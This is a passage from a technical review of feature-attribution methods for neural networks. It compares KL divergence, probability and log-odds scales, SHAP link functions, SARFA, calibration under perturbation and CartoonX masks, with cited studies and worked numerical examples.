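| **Distribution-aware** | | | |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
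| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | not run |
| **Class-dependent** | | | |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

SHAP-KL scored clearly better than SHAP-S on the heart traces. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap on the other two datasets, and SHAP-S scored slightly better on the discharge summaries. The difference was much larger on 5,000 everyday images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, where SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S −1.461. FastSHAP-KL also scored much better than FastSHAP on the retinal photographs. But REAL-X, which had the best score on the heart traces, had the second worst on the retinal photographs, so distribution-aware methods don't always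 score well.

The evaluation also favours KL divergence. The expected log-probability of the label is −KL(p ‖ p_S) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the explanation. Jethani and colleagues use this to prove that, without access to the true labels, the best explanation by iAUC minimises KL divergence averaged over n. Their three distribution-aware methods were therefore optimising something close to the test score, and still lost to LIME on one dataset. All three use KL divergence, so we can't tell from the experiments whether another distance would have done as well.

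Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over class-dependent ones that use the true label. When the class-dependent method uses the predicted label instead, they make no general recommendation and suggest plotting the curve for each candidate method. They also think a class score is appropriate when the user is interested in the same class for every input. For example, a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it inhibit bacterial growth does not need an explanation that also preserves the evidence against inhibition.

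### Leaks that KL divergence doesn't prevent

An explanation can also leak information through the pattern of hidden features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies this in systems that jointly train a selector network, which chooses features, and a predictor network, which sees only the chosen ones. Suppose an ice cream shop makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day by replacing it with 0, and the predictor can learn that 0 means warm. The predictions remain accurate, but the explanations imply that temperature doesn't matter on warm days.

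INVASE, which can leak in this way, minimises the KL divergence between the predictions from the full input and those from the selected features. This compares the whole distribution, but the divergence can be small just because the predictor recovered the right answer from the pattern of zeros. REAL-X avoids the problem by training the predictor first, on randomly hidden features. Ellinson and colleagues instead replace hidden features with random draws from each feature's own distribution, so that no single value marks a feature as hidden. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for ruling out leakage and concludes that existing selection methods don't meet them.

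The removal method can also make a class look too likely. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical image classifier that shifts towards "healthy" when someone masks unimportant regions, even though the tumour is still visible. A score for "healthy" would then partly reflect the masking, and so would a KL divergence from the original prediction. A different measure of output change cannot correct this, but a surrogate trained on masked inputs may reduce it.

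### LIPEx: one surrogate for all the classes

SHAP-KL gives each feature one score for the whole distribution, so the reader can't tell from it which classes the feature supports. LIPEx, which fits a softmax model by squared Hellinger distance, gives each feature a score for every class. Zhu and colleagues designed it for people debugging a classifier, who may want to know how a feature affects the classes the network did not predict.

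LIME could provide this if we ran it once per class, but Zhu and colleagues object that its linear model is unbounded, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. They also object that LIME selects features separately for each class, so a word may have a score for "joy" but none for "sadness". LIPEx fits all the classes together as softmax(Wz), where z records which features are present and W has one row per class and one column per feature. This form suits many networks, because a network with the common ReLU activation is linear within small regions up to its final softmax.

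Zhu and colleagues mention KL divergence as another distance the fit could use, but leave it to future work. The fit also penalizes large entries in W. Adding the same number to every entry in a column doesn't change the probabilities, so the penalty pushes each column to sum to zero. An entry of +2 for "joy" therefore means that the word raises the logit for joy by 2 relative to the average class.

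On 500 inputs, the total variation between LIPEx's probabilities and the network's was mostly close to zero. Zhu and colleagues also removed the features that LIPEx ranked highest for the predicted class and checked whether LIPEx could predict the network's new label. It predicted the label correctly for 80% to 90% of inputs after they removed one feature, and for 69% to 74% after they removed five.

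Removing LIPEx's top five features changed the predicted label for 92% of newsgroup posts, compared with 90% for LIME. The figures were 80% and 75% on short emotional texts, and 87% and 80% for one image network. The two methods tied at 77% on a second image network. These comparisons use only the row of W for the predicted class, so they don't test the scores for the other classes, which are the main reason to use LIPEx.

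### SARFA: discounting changes to the alternatives

Explanations of game-playing agents have used a distribution-wide comparison for the opposite purpose. Such an agent predicts the total future reward from taking each available action, called the action's Q-value, and plays the action with the highest one. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) aims to identify the parts of a position that matter specifically to the chosen action.

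"Explain Your Move" criticises two earlier methods. Greydanus and colleagues score a feature by half the squared L2 distance between the action probabilities before and after a perturbation, or by half the squared change in the estimated value of the whole position. Iyer and colleagues use the change in the chosen action's Q-value. In one chess position, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, which traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so both methods highlight it. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive, which changes the action probabilities even though the value of the chosen move stays the same.

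SARFA, the method that Puri and colleagues propose, deals with the two pieces separately. It applies a softmax to the Q-values and calculates Δp, the fall in the chosen action's probability when the feature is removed. Removing White's queen lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount, so Δp is close to zero. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the remaining Q-values, and computes the KL divergence D between the resulting distributions, with the perturbed one first. The score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

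K = 1/(1 + D)

score = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

A large change among the other actions makes D large and K small, which lowers the score. This reduction is needed for the pawn because raising the value of another move lowers the chosen move's softmax probability, so Δp alone would assign the pawn some importance.

But the discount is often mild because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. If Δp is 0.161 and the other actions don't change relative to one another, the score is 0.278. D would have to rise to about 7.2 to halve that score. The discount is therefore strongest for features that greatly reduce the chosen action's probability.

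SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. If the Q-values of three actions are 4, 2 and 0, and removing a feature lowers the first to 3, the feature's score is 0.278. Multiplying all the Q-values by 10 wouldn't change which action the agent plays, but the score would fall to 0.00009, because the softmax would give that action almost all the probability before and after the removal. Anyone who uses SARFA should check the scale of the Q-values before applying it to a new agent.

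Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people solve chess puzzles. Forty players with ratings of 1600 to 2000 attempted 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the important pieces:

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps helped players, and the other two kinds appear to have made them play worse. Puri and colleagues write that the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method were marginally better than no map, but their own figures contradict this. They give no confidence intervals.

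In another test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles. SARFA matched their majority judgment better than either earlier method, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The harmonic mean also did better than Δp alone, K alone, or the average, geometric mean or minimum of the two. These results support including the KL term, at least for finding the pieces that people consider relevant. Stockfish may have relied on other pieces, and neither test would show that.

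The evidence from other games is weaker because it consists of selected examples. In a Go position, Greydanus and colleagues' method highlighted almost every stone, while SARFA highlighted four threatening white stones and the black stones around them. SARFA's maps for Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders were also more focused. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA can miss interactions between features because it removes them one at a time, and that it assigns no importance to empty squares, which can be decisive in chess.

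### The same change with opposite effects

SHAP-KL gives a feature more credit if removing it changes the distribution a lot, whereas SARFA gives it less credit if the change is among the other actions. We compare them on three actions with Q-values of 4, 2 and 0. For simplicity, the last column uses KL(p‖q) over all the actions, which is how much SHAP-KL's u(S) falls when one feature is removed from the full input.

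| Effect of removing the feature | New Q-values | Δp | D | SARFA score | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action gets worse | 3, 2, 0 | 0.161 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.073 |
| Third action gets better | 4, 2, 2.73 | 0.161 | 0.85 | 0.248 | 0.162 |
| The other two swap | 4, 0, 2 | 0 | 1.52 | 0 | 0.203 |
| All get worse equally | 2.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods rank the first three features in opposite orders. Both ignore the last feature, which the method of Iyer and colleagues would rank highest because perturbing it lowers the chosen action's Q-value by 1.5.

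The orders differ because the methods serve different purposes. A chess puzzle has one correct move, so a map that points strongly towards it is useful, and overstating the move's certainty does the player no harm. Jethani and colleagues consider a model that gives a patient a 52% risk of death, and a clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of the patient's notes. Hiding the evidence that the patient will survive could affect their care.

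SARFA's discount also makes sense only for explaining a single decision. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separates methods that explain one action from those that explain a sequence of interactions or an agent's whole policy. A feature that reorders the rejected actions is irrelevant to the decision the agent just made, but it could matter a lot to someone predicting what the agent will do in similar positions.

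Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that scores for the chosen action don't explain why the agent preferred it to the alternatives. They score each feature for every action and assign it to the action it supports most. To test these explanations without relying on anyone's opinion about which features should matter, they take a vote among the features the agent could soon reach and measure how often the winning action is the one the agent chose.

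Scoring every class separately keeps the information that a single distance loses, but Jethani and colleagues doubt that people will read a separate explanation for each class. A reader could manage three explanations, but not one for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000. If only one alternative matters, the logit difference between the two answers is simpler.

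## Scoring removed features by probability or by log-odds

A signed score for one class still requires a scale for the subtraction. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, describe three scales for methods that remove one feature at a time. Let p be the probability of the chosen class given the full input, and p′ its probability without the feature.

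- Difference of probabilities: p − p′
- Information difference: log₂ p − log₂ p′
- Weight of evidence: log₂[p/(1 − p)] − log₂[p′/(1 − p′)]

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the class, and its logarithm is the log-odds. A weight of evidence of 1 bit means the feature doubles the odds. In the dog photograph, covering the snout lowers the dog probability from 0.867 to 0.604. The snout therefore scores 0.263 by difference of probabilities, 0.52 bits by information difference and 2.09 bits by weight of evidence.

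A difference of probabilities always lies between −1 and 1. The information difference is infinite if one of the probabilities is 0, and weight of evidence is infinite if one of them is 0 or 1. A common remedy is the Laplace correction, which replaces p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With 1,000 examples and two classes, a probability of 1 becomes 1001/1002, so weight of evidence cannot exceed about 20 bits. With a million examples, the limit is about 40 bits. The largest scores on a map can therefore depend on the size of the training set. The correction also matters when there are few examples per class. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 classes, it turns a probability of 1 into 0.909.

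### Weight of evidence in image networks

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf et al., 2017) applied weight of evidence to image classifiers. To remove a 10×10-pixel patch, the method replaces it with random samples that fit the surrounding pixels. It averages the class probability over 10 samples, applies the Laplace correction, and subtracts the resulting log-odds from those of the full image. Patches overlap, so each pixel's score is the average over all patches that contain it.

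The sign is useful in Zintgraf and colleagues' maps. For a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image network, classifies as a cockatoo, the bird's face counts as evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of its body count against it. The second most likely class is white wolf, and the researchers think the network probably treats those parts as evidence for the wolf.

They also compared these maps with maps of the change in the class's logit. For a photograph of an elephant, the three most likely classes are all kinds of elephant, and their logit maps look similar because the same features support all three. The log-odds maps differ, and the ears turn out to separate the winning class from the other two. This happens because the log-odds of class c depend on every logit:

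log-odds of c = z_c − ln Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k)

With more than two classes, "logit" and "log-odds" are not interchangeable. Covering the snout lowers the dog logit by 1 but lowers the dog's log-odds by 1.45 in natural logarithms. The grass patch lowers every logit by 1.5 and does not change the log-odds. A patch that raises all the elephant logits equally hardly changes the log-odds of any one elephant class, because most of the remaining probability belongs to the other two elephant classes.

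Zintgraf and colleagues selected most of their examples from a small set of images and did not measure whether weight of evidence finds important pixels better than a difference of probabilities does. Their maps therefore show how weight of evidence scores pixels, but not that it is the better choice.

### One feature for the prediction and one against

In a hypothetical two-class network, the predicted class has log-odds of 3 (using natural logarithms), or a probability of 0.953. Feature A contributes +1.0 to the log-odds and feature B contributes −1.2. Removing A lowers the log-odds to 2, and removing B raises them to 4.2.

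| Scale | Full input | Without A | Without B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 2 | 4.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Probability | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.985 | 0.072 | −0.033 |
| Log-probability | −0.049 | −0.127 | −0.015 | 0.078 | −0.034 |
| Log-probability of the other class | −3.049 | −2.127 | −4.215 | −0.922 | 1.166 |

By magnitude, B ranks first on the log-odds scale, but A ranks first on the probability scale, with more than twice B's score. The probability scale compresses evidence against a confident prediction because removing such evidence can only push the probability towards 1, and here the probability can rise by at most 0.047. Even if B contributed −12 instead of −1.2, its score would still be smaller than A's. Any feature that contributes more than about +0.75 outranks any feature that counts against the prediction, however strongly.

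This can happen even when the network isn't very confident. With the same two contributions, A ranks first by probability whenever the full input gives the predicted class a probability above about 0.58. If the probability starts at 0.5, removing A lowers it by 0.231 and removing B raises it by 0.269, so B ranks first on both scales. This compression of probability changes near 1 is related to saturation, and it can hide attention heads that lower a language model's score for the correct answer.

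The information difference ranks features differently depending on the class being scored. A ranks first for the predicted class and B ranks first for the other class. In a two-class problem, switching classes should only reverse the sign of each score, as it does with probability and log-odds.

### When evidence adds up

The main argument for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule. Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, write it as

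log-odds of c given x = log-odds of c before seeing x + ln[P(x | c)/P(x | not c)]

The last term is the weight of evidence of the whole input. If the features are independent given the class, it splits into one term per feature, and each term is the same whatever the other features are. The change in probability due to a feature still depends on the other features. For example, evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.25 raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.20, but it raises 0.50 to 0.69.

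A naive Bayes classifier assumes this independence. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with an example in which such a classifier predicts whether a Titanic passenger survived. The survival rate for all passengers is 32%, and the prediction for an adult woman in third class is 67%. Her sex counts strongly for survival, her class counts against it, and being an adult counts slightly against it. The three contributions add up to 1.46 on the log-odds scale. If she had travelled in first class, the contribution of her sex would be the same on this scale, but the corresponding change in probability would be different.

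Neural networks don't generally treat features as independent, so single-feature weights of evidence may not add up even on the log-odds scale. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that the sum can be too small or too large. Duplicate fields in a credit record both score zero, and two fields that predict default only in combination each get the full weight of evidence, as with other scores that remove one feature at a time.

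The independence argument therefore supports log-odds most strongly for models that are nearly additive in log-odds, such as logistic regression. For a deep network, it gives reason to expect log-odds scores to depend less on the starting probability, but they may still depend heavily on the other features.

### The case for probability

Log-odds keep growing when the probability has almost stopped changing. A feature that raises the probability from 0.99999 to 0.999999 has a weight of evidence of 2.30, slightly more than the 2.20 of a feature that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. Yet the second feature could change almost any decision based on the prediction, whereas the first would matter only where the stakes are enormous. A network's one-in-a-million error rate is also very hard to verify, so the larger score is less trustworthy.

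People also use probabilities to compare a risk with a threshold or calculate an expected loss. In a GitHub discussion of the SHAP software, one contributor considers log-odds the more natural scale for adding and subtracting, but concedes that people understand a 10% change more intuitively than a change of 3 bits.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that probabilities can mislead people too. A final probability combines the evidence with the base rate, which is how common the class is, and people are known to be bad at separating the two. Their explanations show the base rate as its own bar. For one tissue sample that a classifier labels malignant, the base rate, radius and area all count slightly against malignancy, while the concavity and compactness of the cells count very strongly for it. They did not test whether people understand this display better than one in probabilities, and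 they call for human evaluation. The intuition about 10% changes is also untested there, so neither argument shows which scale readers would understand better.

It is often practical to rank features by log-odds and print the probabilities with and without each feature next to the scores. A reader would then see that feature B is stronger evidence than feature A, but that removing B would raise the probability only from 0.953 to 0.985.

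### Link functions and Shapley values

In a Shapley calculation, the link function sets the scale by transforming the model's output before the calculation divides it among the features. SHAP, a widely used Python library, offers two links in its model-agnostic explainer. The default, "identity", leaves the output unchanged, so the scores for a model that outputs probabilities add up to a difference in probability. The "logit" link converts the output to log-odds, so the scores add up to a difference in log-odds. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's general method corresponds to the identity link, because it divides a change in the class probability.

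The two-feature example shows how averaging over subsets changes the comparison. If removing a feature replaces it with a fixed value, the log-odds are 3.2 with neither feature, 4.2 with only A, 2 with only B and 3 with both. With the logit link, A's Shapley value is exactly 1.0 and B's is exactly −1.2. With the identity link, we average each feature's effect over the two orders:

- A: ½[(0.985 − 0.961) + (0.953 − 0.881)] = 0.048
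- B: ½[(0.881 − 0.961) + (0.953 − 0.985)] = −0.056

B now ranks first on both scales, whereas A ranked first by probability when we removed one feature at a time. The two Shapley values must add up to the difference between the full and empty outputs, which is negative on both scales, so B's negative value must be larger in magnitude than A's positive one. With more features, the scales can again disagree about which of two opposing features has the larger effect.

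Probability and log-odds can also give conflicting scores when a model has only two features, if removing a feature means averaging over the values it might have taken. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. On the log-odds scale, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. On the probability scale, the Shapley value also depends on how much both features vary.

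Suppose two features have the same coefficient and are the same small amount above their means, but the first varies much more across the population. They get the same score in log-odds, but the first scores higher in probability because learning its value removes more uncertainty about the outcome. For the same reason, a feature exactly at its mean scores zero in log-odds but can score above zero in probability.

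Kumar and Chandran simulated a million inputs for each of several settings. The table shows how often the log-odds and probability scores disagreed when the average log-odds were 0. The spread is the standard deviation of each feature's contribution to the log-odds.

| Spread of the two contributions | Different sign | Different most important feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
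| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |

When contributions are small, probability is nearly linear in log-odds, so the choice hardly matters. The last row is much more extreme than most real models. In the middle row, raising the average log-odds to 1 increased the disagreements to 10.71% and 5.53%. These figures come from a model with two features, so they are weak evidence of how often explanations of an image network would change, but they show that a score's sign can reverse even when the model and the removal method stay the same.

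Kumar and Chandran recommend choosing the scale according to how the model is used. A bank should explain the probability if it estimates default rates, and the decision if it only accepts or rejects applications. They acknowledge that Shapley values for a yes-or-no decision jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

We can also compute log-odds Shapley values in two ways, which can give different results. We can supply a model that outputs log-odds and use the identity link, which averages log-odds over the possible values of the missing features. Or we can supply a model that outputs probabilities and use the logit link, which averages the probabilities before converting the result to log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The first method gives an average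 of 2, but the second gives 1.05. If the log-odds with the full input are 4, the missing features contribute 2 under the first method and 2.95 under the second.

Sudjianto and Burakov prefer to average the probabilities and then convert the average to log-odds. They prefer this order because it gives the log-odds given only the known features, provided the model's probabilities are correct and the missing values come from the right conditional distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues' method also averages before converting. A paper that reports "SHAP values in log-odds" should therefore state which model output it gave the explainer.

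Finished scores can be converted from one scale to the other only approximately. The method suggested in the GitHub discussion multiplies all the scores by one factor so that they add up to the transformed output. In the two-feature example, this turns the log-odds scores into 0.041 and −0.050, compared with exact probability scores of 0.048 and −0.056. Multiplying by a single factor also cannot change the ranking, so this method cannot be used to check whether the ranking depends on the scale.

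### Calibration under perturbation

Both scales rely on the network's probabilities being meaningful after a feature has been removed. When a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8, for example, it is right 80% of the time. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that common classifiers are often badly calibrated on the perturbed inputs that explanations use.

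Their theory shows why this matters for global explanations, which measure how much a set of features S reduces the average log loss. They prove that this reduction equals

baseline bias + I(f_S, Y) − calibration error of f_S

where f_S is the model's output when it receives only the features in S, and I(f_S, Y) is the information that this output carries about the true label Y. A set of features can therefore look unimportant just because the network is overconfident or underconfident when the others are missing.

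The corresponding theorem for explanations of single inputs is much weaker. With probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual explanation and the one a calibrated model would give is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 ln(1/δ)). At 95% confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can never exceed 4. The bound is therefore uninformative at that confidence level, and the evidence for calibrating local explanations has to come from the experiments.

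Decker and colleagues' remedy, ReCalX, divides the logits by a temperature that depends on the fraction of features removed. They fit each temperature on labelled validation examples with that fraction removed. The predicted label never changes, because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order. For ResNet50, an image network, with removed regions set to zero, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. Ordinary temperature scaling, which fits one temperature on unaltered images, reduced it only to 0.181. For a vision transformer, ordinary scaling increased the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306.

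Recalibration can change the sign of a feature's score on either scale. Suppose the network in the two-feature example is well calibrated on the full input but needs a temperature of 1.5 when one feature is missing. The log-odds without B become 4.2/1.5 = 2.8, which is below the 3 for the full input. B now counts slightly in favour of the prediction, scoring +0.2 in log-odds and +0.010 in probability. A single temperature for all inputs could not change the sign, because it would multiply every log-odds score by the same positive factor.

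The evidence that ReCalX improves explanations is fairly good for tabular data. Decker and colleagues removed the features with the highest average Shapley values, retrained the model and measured the increase in loss. On an electricity price dataset, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking. For images, they showed that explanations changed less when the input changed slightly, which is desirable but doesn't show that the explanations highlighted the right regions. They also didn't compare probability with log-odds scores, so it's unclear whether calibration would make the two scales agree more often.

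Calibration also limits comparisons between models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains a logistic regression through its log-odds and a small neural network through its logit before the sigmoid. It treats these outputs as different scales, so it compares only rankings within each model. For a two-class model, both outputs are formally log-odds, since the sigmoid converts log-odds into a probability. Comparing only rankings is still sensible, because a score of 2 from an overconfident model represents less evidence than a score of 2 from a calibrated one.

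Log-odds are also difficult to use when a language model writes its probability estimates as text. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) allows the explained output to be either a probability or a logit. An estimate of "100%" has infinite log-odds, and rounding 99.6% down to 99% lowers the log-odds by 0.92. Anyone who uses log-odds for such estimates has to choose a cap, which will determine the largest scores.

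## Masks found by optimisation

When we remove one feature at a time, only the value of the output-change measure matters. A search for the best mask also follows the measure's gradient at every step, so the measure's range and slope can affect the explanation. Rate-distortion explanations are a useful case because one group tried four measures with the same method.

### Rate-distortion explanations

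Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, borrowed from lossy compression, where the rate is the size of the compressed file and the distortion is the error in the reconstruction. In their version, the compressed file is a set S of input components to keep. They replace all other components with random values and define the distortion of S as half the expected squared change in the classifier's score. The explanation is the smallest S that keeps the distortion below a chosen limit.

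If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the squared change is 1 when the answer flips and 0 otherwise, and the distortion is half the probability of a flip. Macdonald and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is extremely hard even in this simple case. Keeping all d components gives a set at most d times the smallest size, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1.

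They therefore search over continuous masks, with random values as the filler. For a mask s, the perturbed input is s⊙x + (1 − s)⊙n, where n is random and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The search minimises

expected distortion + λ‖s‖₁

where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and λ is the price of keeping a component.

The squared change has a practical advantage here, because its expected value depends only on the mean and variance of the perturbed score:

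½E[(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²] = ½(Φ(x) − E[Φ(y)])² + ½Var[Φ(y)]

Here Φ(x) is the original score and Φ(y) is the perturbed score. Macdonald and colleagues estimate the mean and variance by passing them through the network layer by layer, which avoids sampling. Expected KL divergence also depends on the average of ln Σ exp(z_k) over the perturbed logits, so it would need a further approximation. Later versions sample the random values instead, which works with any differentiable measure.

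Macdonald and colleagues computed their masks from the logit of the predicted label, on handwritten digits and on small photographs. To test a mask, they started with a random image and restored the original components in order of importance. On the digits, distortion fell faster with their masks than with any other method they tried. On the photographs, it fell fastest at first, but other methods had lower distortion once more of the image was restored. They tuned λ on one image from each dataset and chose 0.5 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs, so the right λ can differ tenfold even when the measure of output change stays the same.

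### How CartoonX finds a mask

CartoonX applies the same objective to an image's wavelet coefficients, each of which describes detail of a particular size at a particular place. A sparse mask on pixels tends to look speckled, whereas a few wavelet coefficients can produce smooth areas with some sharp edges. Kolek and colleagues compute an explanation as follows:

1. Convert the image into k wavelet coefficients h, and set every entry of the mask s to 1.
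2. Draw 64 sets of random coefficients v, using the mean and standard deviation of the image's own coefficients at each scale.
3. Form s⊙h + (1 − s)⊙v for each set, convert the results back into images, and clip the pixels to the valid range.
4. Run the classifier on the 64 images and average their distortions from the original output.
5. Add λ‖s‖₁, take a gradient step on s with the Adam optimiser, and clip s to between 0 and 1.
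6. After 2,000 rounds of steps 2 to 5, multiply the coefficients of the greyscale image by the final mask and convert the product back into an image.

The explanation is a simplified picture that should be enough for the network to make the same prediction. For a photograph classified as "basketball", it shows the player and the basket but blurs the crowd. Keeping a large blurry area takes only a few coefficients, so fine detail in the explanation is stronger evidence of importance than a smooth patch.

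The search starts from an unaltered image, where squared label error and KL divergence have zero gradient. The first step therefore depends only on the penalty, which lowers every entry of the mask. Either measure affects the search only after the noise has changed the output.

### Distortions for photographs, sounds and radio maps

In their chapter on the general framework, Kolek and colleagues recommend choosing the distortion to suit the model's task and the purpose of the explanation. They define four:

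| Distortion | What it compares | Where they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared logit error | The predicted label's logit | Instrument sounds |
| Squared label error | The predicted label's softmax probability | Photographs |
| Squared L2 distance, all outputs | Every output of a regression model | Given as a general option |
| Squared L2 distance, some outputs | A chosen subset of the outputs | Radio maps |

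Adding a constant a to every logit affects squared logit error but not squared label error, as in the grass patch example. The shift multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^a, and this factor cancels in the division. If the replacement noise lowers every logit by 3, squared logit error is 9, and a search that uses this measure would keep extra components just to raise the logits back to their original level.

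In one experiment, Kolek and colleagues tested whether an instrument classifier relied more on the magnitudes of the frequencies or on their phases. The mask had only two entries, λ was 30, and the distortion was squared logit error. For organs, the search gave magnitude an importance of 0.829 and phase an importance of 1.0. For mallet instruments, they were only 0.005 and 0.217, because replacing the entire signal caused little distortion compared with the penalty. Kolek and colleagues conclude that λ may need adjusting for different inputs, especially when the distortion uses logits.

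The organ result also shows why λ has to change with the measure. Keeping 0.829 of the magnitude and all of the phase adds a penalty of 30 × 1.829, or about 55. A mask with a penalty that large can be optimal only because squared logit error has no upper limit. Squared label error cannot exceed 1, so with λ still at 30, the two entries of the best mask could add up to at most 0.033 for any instrument.

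The radio maps come from a regression network that estimates signal strength across a city from the positions of transmitters, a map of the buildings and some measurements. In one example, the map lacked a building, but the network's estimate contained the building's radio shadow. Kolek and colleagues wanted to know whether the shadow came from the measurements or from the pattern of other buildings. They measured L2 distance only inside a small box around the place of interest. A distance over the whole city could have favoured components that affect many places but are unrelated to the shadow.

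They found this mask by matching pursuit, which starts with an empty mask and repeatedly adds whichever building or measurement leaves the lowest distortion. It stops when the distortion is low enough or after a set number of steps, so it needs no λ. Each step depends only on how the candidates rank, so L2 distance and squared L2 would add the same components in the same order, as long as each mask produces a single perturbed output. With one way of filling in the missing measurements, the most influential components were measurements inside the shadow. With another, measurements just in front of the missing building also mattered. Both results suggest that the network relied on the measurements to fill in the building.

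### The four-measure test

Kolek and colleagues ran CartoonX with four distortions, all computed from softmax probabilities:

- squared label error
- the distance between the predicted label's probability and 1
- L2 distance
- KL divergence

They compared the explanations by eye, side by side in one figure, and observed no significant effect of the measure. They did not calculate how much the four masks agreed, so the figure cannot rule out moderate differences. Some differences would also be invisible, because the picture shows each mask entry multiplied by the image's own coefficient, and an entry hardly affects the picture if that coefficient is close to zero.

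The same figure does show that a visual comparison can detect large effects. When Kolek and colleagues replaced the missing coefficients with zeros instead of random noise, the explanations became much less meaningful. The type of wavelet made little difference, except that the Haar wavelet produced pictures made of large squares. For the images shown, the measure mattered less than the replacement, probably because a different replacement changes every image the network receives during the search, whereas a different measure changes only how the search weighs the outputs.

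Several details of the test are unclear. Kolek and colleagues do not say whether they retuned λ for each measure, or which direction of KL divergence they used. Their definition averages the distortion, but the published algorithm squares it first. For the predicted label's probability, the square could just be notation for squared label error. For KL divergence, squaring literally would turn a distortion of 7 into 49.

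The distance from 1 also differs from the other three measures in being smallest when the network is completely confident. (The printed formula uses the probability for the original image, which no mask can change, but the description makes clear that the search maximises the probability for the masked image.) Suppose the network gives a photograph a dog probability of 0.867. One mask preserves that probability, and another hides a cat's tail and raises it to 0.95. Squared label error is 0 for the first mask and 0.007 for the second, so the first scores better. The distance from 1 is 0.133 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the mask that hides the tail scores better on this measure.

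Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) adopt this aim in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. Their method, ShearletX, succeeds CartoonX and masks shearlet coefficients, which represent edges more efficiently than wavelets do. It maximises the expected class probability, minus a penalty on the mask and another on the brightness left in the explanation. They write that CartoonX is the wavelet version without the second penalty. But this is true only if CartoonX uses the unsquared distance from 1, since minimising 1 − q_c is the same as maximising q_c. Anyone who takes the objective from the ShearletX paper will be using a different measure from the squared label error in the framework chapter.

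The ShearletX paper also reports the retained probability, which is the class probability after masking divided by the class probability before. In the dog example, the mask that hides the tail has a retained probability of 1.10. A value above 1 means the network is more confident in the class when it sees the masked image than when it sees the original.

Two groups have since repeated parts of the CartoonX work. Dubbeldam, Eijpe and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX*, confirmed that the explanations are piecewise smooth and that CartoonX reaches lower distortion with fewer coefficients than other methods. They also found that it works almost as well on a vision transformer, though some of the original settings were unclear from the paper and code. Taslimi, Foeng and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of 'CartoonX'*, examined similar claims about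 smoothness and distortion. Neither group lists the choice of measure among the claims it checked, so the original figure remains the main evidence on that choice.

### A ceiling on the size of the mask

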